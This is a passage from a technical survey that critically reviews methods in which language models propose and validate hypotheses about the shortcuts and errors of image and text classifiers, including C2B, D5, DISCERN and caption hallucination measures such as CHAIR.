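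Some cues don't appear in captions but do appear in the records that accompany an image. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the records of correctly classified cancer patients from RSNA-Mammo, a set of mammograms. The records included age, breast implants, the machine used and technical settings from the image file. GPT-4o proposed attributes, which Ghosh and colleagues checked against the real values in the records. This check doesn't reuse the classifier's features, so it avoids the problem with the similarity score.

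Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10% between two ways of encoding brightness. Neither gap proves that the classifier relies on age or brightness encoding. Breast tissue usually becomes less dense with age, which makes tumours easier to see, so older patients may simply be easier cases. This analysis also may not need a language model, since a short program could compute the error rate for every value of the dozen or so fields. A language model would be more useful for free-text notes, or for suggesting which of thousands of combinations to test.

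The version without captions drops the retrieval step. Instead, LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that accepts images, describes each correctly classified photograph, and GPT-4o reads the descriptions. For X-rays, the specialised models cheXagent and RaDialog generate the text. Ghosh and colleagues report that this version performs comparably to the standard one on photographs but worse on X-rays, where real radiology reports gave better results than generated ones.

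Dropping retrieval also removes the classifier's errors from the language model's input, which is a weakness even where the results hold up. In the constructed table, 152 of the 172 correctly classified waterbirds (88%) are on water. A perfect classifier would get all 200 right, and 80% of those are on water. Descriptions of correct predictions would mostly mention water in both cases. On their own, they would give little reason to suspect one classifier more than the other, so the later slice test would have to distinguish them.

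### Hypotheses written without any errors

A language model that knows bird photographs often show water may not need to read about the classifier's mistakes. HiBug, by Chen, Li and Xu, asks a language model directly for possible biases in the task. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups HiBug with methods that first generate concepts to describe a dataset and then measure the classifier's performance on combinations of them. Ghosh and colleagues object that HiBug produces superficial keywords because it doesn't use text from the data.

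*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) generates candidate keywords without using images. The language model Llama 2 writes captions suited to the task, and YAKE extracts keywords from them. A template then combines each keyword with a class name, and a stand-in model that accepts text estimates how much the keyword affects the error.

Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier-to-Bias*, go further and do without labelled data altogether. Their system, C2B, gives Llama 3.1 8B a description of the task and the name of a class. The model proposes attributes with their possible values, such as an expression that may be smiling or angry, and writes a caption for each value. C2B then retrieves 20 images per caption, either with the search engine Bing or from Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M), a large set of web images, and runs the classifier on them. The bias score of a value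 b is

φ(b) = A(b) − mean of A over the other values of the same attribute

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the class. If accuracy on waterbirds were 95% on water and 50% on land, "water" would score 0.45 and "land" −0.45.

Guimard and colleagues compared C2B with B2T, which does use the errors. They counted an annotated attribute as a true bias if the classifier's accuracy on a class differed by more than 5 percentage points between images with the attribute and images without it. CelebA has annotations for facial attributes, and ImageNet-X for 16 factors such as orientation. The table gives the share of true biases that each method found with the correct sign, found with the wrong sign (predicting higher accuracy where it is lower) or missed.

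| Dataset and classifier | Method | Correct sign | Wrong sign | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FaceXFormer | B2T | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| | C2B with Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| | C2B with CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50 | B2T | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| | C2B with Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| | C2B with CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

C2B found two to five times as many biases as B2T. On ImageNet-X, however, both methods got the sign right only about half of the time, so their scores were no better than chance at predicting which images are harder for the classifier. Poor retrieval is one likely reason, since LLaVA-1.5 13B classified fewer than half of the retrieved images as showing both the right class and the right attribute. That leaves roughly eight or nine usable images per caption.

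The comparison puts B2T at a disadvantage, so these numbers don't show that reading errors is useless. Guimard and colleagues matched proposals to annotations by the similarity of their wording. C2B proposes names of attributes, like the annotations, while B2T proposes words from captions, and "actress" may not count as a match for "male". They also used the same cut-off of 0.05 for C2B's differences in accuracy and B2T's differences in CLIP similarity. Raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered B2T's share of correct finds on CelebA only from 6.0% to 4.3%, so they probably used similarities multiplied by 100. On that scale, even "species", which scored −0.09 on Waterbirds, would count as a bias.

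B2T uses a keyword extractor instead of a language model. The comparison is therefore between a language model that isn't given the errors and a keyword extractor that is, so it can't separate the effect of the errors from that of the language model. A direct test would run LADDER with and without the retrieved sentences, but none of these papers reports one.

The appendix of *Classifier-to-Bias* has the best available figures on how many biases a language model misses when it doesn't see the classifier's errors. Llama 3.1 8B never proposed 71% of the true biases on CelebA and about 67% of those on ImageNet-X, so better retrieval could not have recovered them. A larger model would presumably propose more, but general knowledge would not lead it to propose shortcuts such as a yellow box on the left of a red one or the logo of one particular hospital.

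C2B can also find shortcuts that errors on the validation set don't reveal. Even if every waterbird in that set is on water, C2B can propose water as a cue and look elsewhere for images of waterbirds on land. Guimard and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, which seems right. Their results also need a stricter check before anyone treats them as discoveries. About 68% of the biases that C2B detected on CelebA and 82% on ImageNet-X match no annotation. Some of those may be new, but the list also includes "age" as a bias in recognising young people, a task that is itself about judging age.

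### Showing the images to the model

A captioning model describes an image before anyone has asked about the errors, so it may omit relevant details. A multimodal model, which accepts images along with text, can answer questions about a misclassified image directly. *VISLIX* (2025) applies this approach to detectors, which locate objects such as cars in a scene. GPT-3.5 generates questions for the multimodal model LLaVA about a single false alarm or missed object to find the cause, and the system then summarises the explanations for each slice.

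Asking questions about an image can bring out details that a caption would omit, but an explanation of one image is weak evidence. If a detector misses a car on a wet road at night, the darkness, the reflections and the car's size are all plausible causes, and the image alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Summarising many errors shows which explanations recur. But unless the same questions are also asked about correct detections, a recurring explanation may only describe what most of the images look like, as "bird" did in B2T's keyword list.

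*HiBug2* (2025) avoids that problem by having GPT tag the whole dataset. GPT first generates attributes and a fixed set of tags for each, and a program checks that every tag GPT assigns belongs to the set. Correct predictions and errors receive tags from the same list, so their tag frequencies can be compared. Attributes for elements that don't appear in every image, such as background features, include a "not visible" tag. This tag explicitly records that a cue is missing, which ordinary captions rarely do. The method still depends on GPT including the cue among the attributes.

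*CB-SLICE* ties the explanation more closely to the classifier. It works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then derive the class from them. It looks for error slices among those concepts, so the explanation uses quantities that enter into the decision. But it applies only to classifiers with this design, whereas LADDER can examine an ordinary ResNet.

The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) is instructed to form hypotheses about a classifier's biases and test them with experiments on images, so it doesn't need an error set. It must wait for the confidence scores before interpreting them, test both local and global changes, and answer only after several experiments support its conclusion. One example answer in the prompt describes a dog classifier that gives higher scores to white dogs. Changing a dog's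 colour and measuring the classifier's confidence comes much closer to testing reliance than counting how often white dogs appear among the correct predictions.

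## Reading the errors of text classifiers

The proposer reads the same words as the classifier, without needing a caption. A cue such as "never" therefore can't be left out of the proposer's input, as the metal token can when an X-ray is captioned. The cue is still hard to pick out, because any two sets of sentences differ in topic, length, tone and vocabulary at once.

Much of this work grew out of the broader task of describing how two sets of texts differ. The sets may be a classifier's errors and its correct predictions, or two classes of a dataset, and this choice determines what kind of claim the description can support.

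### Describing the difference between two sets

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two sets and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They used only five because GPT-3 was limited to 2,048 tokens. Five random texts might not show the difference, so they first trained a RoBERTa-Large classifier to tell the sets apart and, for most prompts, chose texts it had classified confidently. Repeating this with different texts gave 60 hypotheses.

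A validator then ranked them. The question-answering model UnifiedQA received 400 random pairs, with one text from each set, and judged which text fitted the hypothesis better. The score of a hypothesis h is its classification accuracy:

CA(h) = P(x₁ fits h better than x₀), for random x₁ from set 1 and x₀ from set 0

An irrelevant hypothesis scores about 0.5, and one that separates the sets perfectly scores 1. The system outputs the five best.

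Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 classification tasks that came with human descriptions of the positive class. They counted the tasks where at least one of the five outputs meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human description. A GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters succeeded on 4 tasks (7%) by itself. Adding the validator raised the count to 17 (31%), fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 33 (61%), and using the 175-billion-parameter version raised it to 41 (76%). The first two conditions used the same proposer, so GPT-3 had often written a good description that reached the top five only when the validator was added.

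Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. GPT-3 described the "objective" class as film plot summaries and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that this was right. The dataset consists of 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb. A classifier can therefore score well on SUBJ by recognising plot summaries, without detecting subjectivity.

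Reading a classifier's errors would probably not have uncovered this. The test sentences come from the same two websites, so a classifier that sorts reviews from summaries makes almost no errors on them. Comparing the two classes worked because it doesn't depend on a classifier's mistakes, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether any classifier trained on SUBJ relies on the source of a sentence.

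Zhong and colleagues did test reliance in one other case. In a collection of text messages labelled as spam or not, the system reported that spam had more hyperlinks. They then took ten of their own research messages that contained links and gave them to a RoBERTa-Large classifier trained on the collection. It classified all ten as spam, and all ten as normal once the links were removed. Ten messages are too few to support the paper's claim that the classifier *always* treats links as spam, but removing the links is a real counterfactual edit and the effect was clear. The weak part was the validator, UnifiedQA, which was worse at detecting hyperlinks than a simple rule would have been.

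The system also rediscovered the negation artifact in MultiNLI. Given the second sentences of entailments and contradictions, it output the hypothesis that contradictions contain "a negative statement".

### D5 and the validity score

The follow-up system, D5, adds a stated goal. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gave the proposer up to 25 texts from each set along with a description of what the user wants to learn, such as how the writing style of good and bad essays differs. The proposer was text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3. It wrote its hypotheses as predicates, and D5 scored each one by its validity:

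V(h) = mean of T(h, x) over set A − mean of T(h, x) over set B

T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that the predicate h is true of the text x. Three crowd workers rate each text, and T is the average of their ratings. Human ratings are expensive, so D5 filters hypotheses with an estimate, V′, that uses ratings from the language model Flan-T5 instead. It keeps a hypothesis if V′ is above zero with a p-value of at most 0.001.

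If set A contains the errors in a class and set B contains the correct predictions, V is the difference between the two frequencies in the frequency claim. In the constructed table of waterbirds, "land" would have a validity of 0.71 − 0.12, or about 0.60. If the sets are instead two classes, V measures a correlation with the label.

D5 is less suited to finding shortcuts that depend on a single word. To stop GPT-3 from proposing things like "uses the word 'hey'", Zhong and colleagues selected the texts for each prompt so that no single word was much more common in one set than in the other. They reasoned that word counts can find such differences anyway. But many annotation artifacts are single words, and this selection would mostly remove a difference in one frequent word from the texts GPT-3 sees. A difference in negation may remain because negation is spread over several words.

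The D5 paper measured accuracy on 300 problems built to have known answers. Each problem had two sets of ten generated texts. The sets differed in the intended way, such as topic, and in a more obvious way that the goal ruled out, such as language. The language model Claude-v1.3 judged whether D5's top answer was equivalent to the intended difference.

| Setting | GPT-4 as proposer | text-davinci-003 as proposer |
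|---|---|---|
| Goal and validator | 27% | 12% |
| Goal only | 8% | 4% |
| Validator only | 15% | 2% |
| Neither | 5% | 1% |

Without the validator, D5 picks one of its hypotheses at random, so the 8% estimates the share of GPT-4's hypotheses that were correct even when it knew the goal. Under a looser standard that also accepts answers similar to the planted difference, the 27% rises to 53% and the 8% to 24%. Real texts were easier than the generated ones. On sets of New York Times articles that differed in topic and location, the full system reached 55% with GPT-4 and 61% with GPT-3.5.

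### From 3,296 discoveries to thirteen

Zhong and colleagues also ran D5 on 675 pairs of real text sets, from airline reviews to song lyrics, and got 3,296 discoveries. They couldn't afford to have people check them all, so they picked 21 by hand that were relevant, typical of possible uses, easy to judge without expert knowledge, and likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. Checking those on held-out texts cost about $1,500. Thirteen passed at a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that on average no more than a tenth of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

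The standard calculation gives twelve discoveries, not thirteen. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which they used, sorts the 21 p-values and accepts the k smallest if the kth is at most (k/21) × 0.10. For k = 13 the limit is 0.062, but the weakest of the thirteen discoveries, that ABC News headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014, has a p-value of 0.070.

A bigger problem is that the thirteen aren't evidence that 62% of D5's output is true, because Zhong and colleagues chose the 21 partly because they looked promising. The limit on false discoveries also doesn't cover the 3,275 hypotheses that nobody checked.

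When people have not rated a hypothesis, a user has only V′, the score from the Flan-T5 validator. Zhong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 71% between V′ and the human score V, and call V′ informative but unreliable. The correlation covers only the thirteen discoveries that passed the human check, so it leaves out the cases a user most needs to know about, where Flan-T5 accepts a hypothesis and people reject it. V′ was higher than V for all thirteen, averaging 0.29 compared with 0.12. The p-values for V′ were tiny, in one case 10⁻³⁵ compared with 0.002 from the human check. They rule out chance, but the validator could still be misjudging thousands of texts in the same direction.

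Later systems keep the two steps but change how hypotheses are checked. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares texts from two language models. For every hypothesis, a model scores held-out texts without being given their source. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction then extends the statistical control to all the hypotheses, but the scores still come from a model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a much looser rule, counting a difference as valid if the property is more than 1% more common in one dataset. With 1,000 documents in each dataset and a property that occurs in 10% of both, a gap of one percentage point or more would appear by chance nearly half the time.

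### Two error analyses

One of the thirteen discoveries concerns the errors of text classifiers. Zhong and colleagues trained one model on MultiNLI and another on SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions, and tested both on MultiNLI. Set A contained the examples that only the MultiNLI model got right, and set B contained those that only the SNLI model got right. D5 generated the hypothesis that set B more often "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech". Human raters put the difference at 0.08, or eight percentage points, while Flan-T5's estimate was 0.24.

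Comparing two models' errors is a good way to rule out some of the rival explanations for an error set. If both models fail on an example because it is mislabelled or too hard, it doesn't count among the errors unique to either model.

Zhong and colleagues' interpretation is less convincing. They suggest that MultiNLI covers more genres and therefore more informal language, which would help the model trained on it. But set B contains the examples on which that model failed. As described, the MultiNLI model did relatively worse on informal text, so either the explanation is wrong or the paper has swapped the two sets. It is easy to find a plausible story for either direction, which is a reason to distrust such stories. The finding also isn't tied to a class, so it isn't yet a shortcut hypothesis.

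A second analysis comes closer to proposing a shortcut. It compared two models from 2022, GPT-3 Instruct Curie and Tk-Instruct-11B, on deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. Both had seen only a few examples of the task. Among statements that undermine the claim, the ones that only Curie got wrong used "positive or uplifting" language more often (V = 0.12). Zhong and colleagues suspect that Curie treated "undermining" as negative in sentiment. This hypothesis links a cue (positive tone) to a class ("supporting"). It would be easy to test by rewriting the statements in a gloomier tone and checking whether Curie's answers change. They report no such test and warn that D5 finds correlations, not causes. If they are right about Curie, its rule came from misinterpreting the instruction, not from a spurious correlation in the task's training data.

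### Describing clusters of errors

D5 searches for predicates that distinguish one whole set of texts from another. A classifier may fail for several unrelated reasons, and a predicate that describes one of these reasons will be true of only a fraction of the errors. The alternative is to cluster the texts first and describe each cluster separately.

Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAL*, took the roughly 2% of texts on which a classifier had the highest loss, meaning that it was confidently wrong. They clustered these texts by the classifier's internal vectors and had GPT-3 name the clusters. For a sentiment classifier with 95% accuracy on Yelp reviews, one name was "frozen custard reviews", a group of 37 reviews on which accuracy was 83%. For film reviews, one name was films starring "Bill". GPT-3 tended to give generic labels like "restaurant reviews" to clusters of more than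 25 texts, so Rajani and colleagues split the larger clusters. Part of each accuracy gap arises because the group includes the high-loss texts used to name it.

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, added a loop that makes the descriptions more specific. They cluster all the validation texts of a class, right and wrong together, by a general-purpose measure of meaning (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small). Clusters typically contain 10 to 60 texts. Those with an error rate above the classifier's average go to GPT-3.5, which writes a one-line predicate. A second model, Mixtral-8x7B, then checks the predicate against each text inside and outside the cluster. If r_in and r_out are the shares of texts for which Mixtral answers yes, the description passes when

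r_in > 0.8 and r_out < 0.2

Otherwise GPT-3.5 receives the texts that the description wrongly covers and tries again, for up to five iterations. "Outside" means the other clusters of the same class, so the description must, for instance, distinguish some science articles from other science articles rather than from sports articles.

One cluster came from the science and technology class of AG News, a collection of news articles. It included a ruling against a Pennsylvania law on blocking websites and a dispute over who regulates internet phone calls. The first description was that the articles "discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". The refined description was that they *debate* legal and regulatory issues in those sectors. Menon and Srivastava count this as a gain in precision, but the difference seems small.

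### What the 80/20 criterion establishes

The criterion doesn't use the classifier's predictions. The prompt that asks GPT-3.5 for a description contains only the cluster's texts and the name of their class, not which texts the classifier got wrong or what it answered instead. The errors determine only which clusters get a description, so any other classifier that did badly on the internet-law cluster would get the same description, whatever its reason for failing.

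The criterion can even reject the correct hypothesis. Suppose the classifier gets half of the internet-law cluster wrong because of the word "federal", which occurs in every misclassified article and in none of the others. "Contains the word 'federal'" would be the ideal shortcut hypothesis, but it is true of only 50% of the cluster, so it fails the 80% threshold. To pass in this cluster, a description has to be true of more than 60% of the errors and more than 60% of the correct predictions. If the classifier gets the whole cluster wrong, this problem disappears, but there are no correct predictions to compare the errors with.

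A description that passes may still pick out the cluster poorly, because far more texts are outside it. The AG News experiment used 1,500 validation articles in four classes, or about 375 per class. Suppose a cluster of 30 articles has an error rate of 50% and the rest of its class has an error rate of 20%. A description that only just passes is true of about 24 articles in the cluster and up to 69 outside it. If the description is unrelated to the errors within the cluster and within the rest of the class, the error rate among those 93 articles is about 28%, compared with 22% for the whole class. Many descriptions will do better than this worst case, but passing the thresholds doesn't guarantee an error slice.

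The refinement loop tests whether a description fits one group of texts better than the neighbouring groups. Menon and Srivastava say that refinement identifies the characteristics that explain the classifier's bias, but the same description can be compatible with several explanations. The classifier may fail on the articles on internet law because it relies on words like "judge", because such articles are rare in the training data, or because "business" would have been an equally good label for them.

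The user study has the same limit, since it tested whether people could tell which texts belonged to a cluster, not whether they could predict when the classifier would get a text wrong or which label it would give. Menon and Srivastava recruited 24 people and showed them either a description of a cluster with many errors or example texts from it. The participants then judged whether new texts belonged to the cluster. Some of these texts came from outside it but closely resembled texts in it. Participants were right 79.2% of the time with descriptions and 62.5% with examples. With descriptions, they also took slightly less time (177 seconds compared with 185) and gave higher ratings for helpfulness (3.83 compared with 3.00), though the difference in ratings was only marginally significant. Descriptions therefore seem to summarize a cluster better than examples do.

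Another drawback, according to Ravuru and Srivastava, who built UNMASK, is that DISCERN's descriptions are not executable. A program can check for the word "federal", but only a person or another model can decide whether an article debates regulatory issues.

Some later work restores the missing information. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) uses a prompt that gives one misclassified text, its correct label and the classifier's label, and asks what could have led to the wrong label. The answer can at least name a cue and the class it leads to, but it is still a guess from one example. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which studies the failures of language models, includes the error in the vector used for clustering, so texts can be grouped by how the model failed as well as by topic. It cautions that a cluster may still mix several causes.

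Sorting errors by cause is hard for language models too. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) had GPT-4o group errors in generated text and compared the results with groups made by people, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping. GPT-4o scored 0.63 to 0.73 on synthetic data but only 0.14 to 0.15 on real data. Standard clustering algorithms scored 0.05 or below on the real data.

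### Retraining as indirect evidence

DISCERN's main evidence comes from repairing the classifier. For each description that passes, GPT-3.5 writes new training texts that fit it, and Menon and Srivastava retrain the classifier with these added. If a description accurately describes the classifier's errors, the new texts should improve the classifier more than texts written without it.

They compared DISCERN with two baselines. In one, GPT-3.5 imitates example texts from the same clusters without any description. In the other, it uses the first description, before refinement. The three datasets are TREC (questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for), AG News, and tweets about COVID sorted by sentiment. These are the accuracies of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, with 500 and 1,000 added texts, averaged over five runs:

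| New training texts | TREC | AG News | COVID tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| From examples only | 77.1% / 78.0% | 80.0% / 80.7% | 51.1% / 48.1% |
| From first description | 77.0% / 79.0% | 79.8% / 81.0% | 51.1% / 48.6% |
| From refined description | 77.2% / 79.2% | 80.4% / 83.4% | 51.6% / 49.1% |

DISCERN beats both baselines in every setting, but mostly by very little. On TREC with 1,000 texts, accuracy rises by 20.7 points, but 19.6 of those points can be gained without any description. AG News with 1,000 texts is the only single setting where DISCERN is significantly better than both baselines. Across all settings combined, Menon and Srivastava report p-values of 0.05 against the baseline that uses examples and 0.09 against the one that uses the first descriptions.

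The gain over the original classifier is large because the original was undertrained. Training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) climbs from zero to its intended value. Here the warm-up was set to 600 steps, but 2,000 TREC questions in batches of 32, repeated three times, take only 189 steps, so training ended with the learning rate at less than a third of its intended value. Adding 1,000 texts extends training to 282 steps, and the added steps use a higher learning rate. Almost any sensible extra data would have helped a classifier in this state. Adding texts generated from clusters that the classifier already handled well would have been a useful control, but the paper doesn't include it.

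The accuracies also come from the validation set, which supplied the clusters and the example texts that GPT-3.5 imitated. This favours all three methods over the original classifier, and it affects the error rates within the clusters most. In the TREC clusters, the median error rate fell from 100% to 0% after retraining, but by then the classifier had trained on close imitations of the same questions. When GPT-3.5 imitated the examples without a description, the median error rate fell to 3.2%.

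Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the refinement loop is responsible for the gains. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the first description did better than the refined one on TREC (81.1% compared with 79.6%) and almost as well on AG News (86.4% compared with 86.9%). With the larger classifier RoBERTa-Large, new texts from refined descriptions raised accuracy on TREC from 70.9% to 88.5%, but examples alone could again provide most of the gain. On the COVID tweets, they lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 47.6%, and the other two methods also lowered it. The COVID results appear only in the appendix version of the table.

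Even a large, clean gain would not show what caused the errors, because adding correctly labelled articles about internet law should help both a classifier that relies on the word "judge" and one that has seen too few such articles.

In a more direct test on errors, reported in DISCERN's appendix, Menon and Srivastava ranked unlabelled texts by their similarity to the descriptions and measured how often the classifier got the top ones wrong. With both the first and the refined descriptions, the error rate was higher than for randomly chosen texts, so the descriptions also help find errors outside the clusters they came from. Picking the texts the classifier was least certain about found more errors than using either kind of description, but it doesn't describe those errors to the user.

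## How false hypotheses arise

A proposer can be wrong far more often than right, as GPT-4 was on D5's planted differences. Some false hypotheses come from captions that mention things that aren't in the images. Others come from the proposer, which may generalise from too few examples or repeat a shortcut memorised from the literature. Still others describe the errors correctly but don't explain them.

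### Objects that are not in the picture

When a captioning model names an object that the image doesn't contain, researchers call it object hallucination. The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It works on COCO, a photo collection in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to a single label ("player" becomes "person") and looks for each object in the image's labels and in captions written by people. An object that appears in neither counts as hallucinated. CHAIR gives one rate per object and one per caption:

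CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

For the models of 2018, now long out of use, CHAIRₛ ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% and CHAIRᵢ from 5.4% to 12.9%. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied CHAIR to newer open models on 5,000 COCO photographs. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated was 22.8% to 25.1% for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 18.3% for InternVL2-8B and 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B.

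This doesn't mean captioning has got worse, because the older models wrote one sentence per image, while the newer ones write several, and hallucinations are more common late in a description. The newer models tested are also small, and the largest commercial models may do better. But most of the pipelines described so far used captioning models this size or smaller. Even at Gemma's rate, if mistakes were independent, 56% of descriptions that name five objects would include at least one absent object.

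CHAIR matches words without regard to context, so it can wrongly count the colour orange as the fruit. Chen and colleagues removed such words. The 80 objects also don't include forests, oceans or chest tubes, which is a bigger limitation for shortcut hypotheses. The rates above therefore don't show how often a captioning model mentions a background or a medical device that isn't in the image.

### Why invented objects look like cues

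Models tend to hallucinate things that usually accompany what is in the picture, which does more harm than random hallucinations would. In *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021), one model added a surfboard to its description of a man on a beach, and another added a frisbee. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, the caption is "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture has no fork. A language model that received only the preceding words also predicted "fork" as the most likely next word.

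Several results suggest that hallucinated words come from the text more than from the image. Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, kept the caption, and found that the model still predicted some of the hallucinated words. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found that words in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions depended significantly less on the image when they named hallucinated objects than when they named real ones. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) used counterfactual images to measure the effect of objects that often occur together, and found that this co-occurrence influenced the models it tested to varying degrees.

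*Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) reports that, in two cases, 20% and 16% of hallucinated objects were the object that appeared most often in the training data with one already mentioned. Real objects also often appear frequently with those already mentioned, so these figures mean little without the same percentages for real objects.

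Biten and colleagues call co-occurrence the main cause of hallucination and tried to break it by training on altered captions such as "a fork is playing with a dog". For one model, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 10.1% to 6.4% when they gave the model a list of the objects in the image, and then to 5.9% when they also altered the captions. Co-occurrence clearly plays a part, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is the main cause.

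A captioning model can invent a surfboard in a beach photograph because surfboards and beaches often appear together. A classifier learns to use the beach as a cue for surfboards for the same reason. The invented objects are therefore plausible cues, which makes this kind of error a particular problem for a pipeline that looks for shortcuts.

### When captioning errors cancel out

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a biased captioning model need not lead to false conclusions. Its system looks for biases in image search. BLIP captions the images, and Llama 3.1 extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. For a query such as "person", the system compares how often the captions mention something, such as smiling, among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

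Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the probability that a caption mentions a cue that is in the image, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the probability that it mentions a cue that isn't. If the cue is in a share p of the images in a group, the expected share of captions that mention it is

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the first term disappears when one group is subtracted from the other:

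observed gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 17. The observed gap has the right sign on average as long as the captioning model is more likely to mention a cue when it is present than when it is absent. This holds even if the rates differ between cues, for example if the model mentions trees too often and ropes too rarely.

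When captions omit a cue, the gap looks smaller than it is. If captions mention a cue in only 30% of the images that contain it, the same true gap would appear as 5 points, which could easily go unnoticed in a small error set. Under these assumptions, a poor captioning model causes a pipeline to miss real cues but doesn't create false ones.

To support the argument, Parent and colleagues show that the frequencies from the captions closely tracked the true labels for types of jewellery. They got similar results when LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL wrote the captions. Their proof assumes that the rates may depend on the cue but not on the group, which is much harder to defend when one of the groups is an error set.

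### Why error sets are different

An error set contains the images that a network found difficult, such as blurred, cluttered or unusual ones. A captioning model is another network, often trained on similar photographs, and it may find the same images difficult. Here is a constructed example in which the cue is equally common in both groups, but the captioning model invents it more often for misclassified images:

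| | Correct | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain the cue | 20% | 20% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Captions that mention the cue | 22% | 34% |

The captioning model causes the entire 12-point gap in the captions. With 200 images in each group, a standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.008. Collecting more images would only make the false result look more certain.

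The captions can also reverse the direction of the difference. Suppose the cue is really in 30% of the correctly classified images and 20% of the misclassified ones. With the same rates, it would appear in 30.5% of the captions of correctly classified images and 34% of the captions of misclassified ones. With 2,000 images in each group, one would expect both differences to be statistically significant. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies researchers' use of language models to label texts, calls it a Type S error when the true labels and the model's labels both give significant results but with opposite signs.

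A validator can also make a false hypothesis look true when no captions are involved. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* instructs its judge to count implicit signs of a property as well as explicit ones. If the judge wrongly finds the property more often in unclear texts, and more of the classifier's errors are unclear, its false-positive rate will be higher for the errors than for the correctly classified texts.

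There is good evidence that these rates vary with the content of an image. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked models that accept images whether a given object was in a photograph. They used a separate object detector to find the photographs in which a suspected cue was most and least likely to be present. These are the average rates of "yes" answers on COCO for two of the five models:

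| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The first two columns of percentages are true-positive rates and the last two are false-positive rates, and both change with the context. The differences are probably larger than for a typical cue, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest gap for each object. The models also answered direct questions instead of writing captions, though Hosseini and colleagues found many cases of the same biases in free descriptions.

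The constructed table of 200 waterbirds shows how this could affect an error set. Land was the background of 20 of the 28 errors and 20 of the 172 correct predictions. If none of the images contained a branch, but a captioning model invented one at GPT-4o-mini's rates, 11.2% of the time on land and 1.4% on water, "branch" would appear in about 8.4% of the captions of errors and 2.5% of the captions of correct predictions, making it more than three times as common among the errors.

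In this case, the false hypothesis would at least lead a careful user to suspect the forest. But anyone who took "branch" literally and tried to repair the classifier with pictures of birds on branches would be correcting for an object that did not contribute to the errors.

### Too few examples

Even with perfect captions, a proposer sees only a sample. Zhong and colleagues' first system gave GPT-3 five texts from each set. If a cue is in 30% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions, five random examples of each will show it more often among the errors only about 66% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, there is a tie or the difference goes the wrong way. (Choosing texts that are easy to tell apart, as their system often did, reduces this problem but makes the examples less typical.)

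Larger samples can still produce coincidences, because there are so many properties a language model could notice. D5 gave its proposer up to 25 texts from each set. A property present in 20% of the texts in both sets has a 5.5% chance of appearing in at least five more of the 25 sampled errors than of the 25 sampled correct predictions. Out of 100 unrelated properties like this, about five or six would look at least 20 percentage points more common among the errors. A proposer asked to find a difference will probably report one of them.

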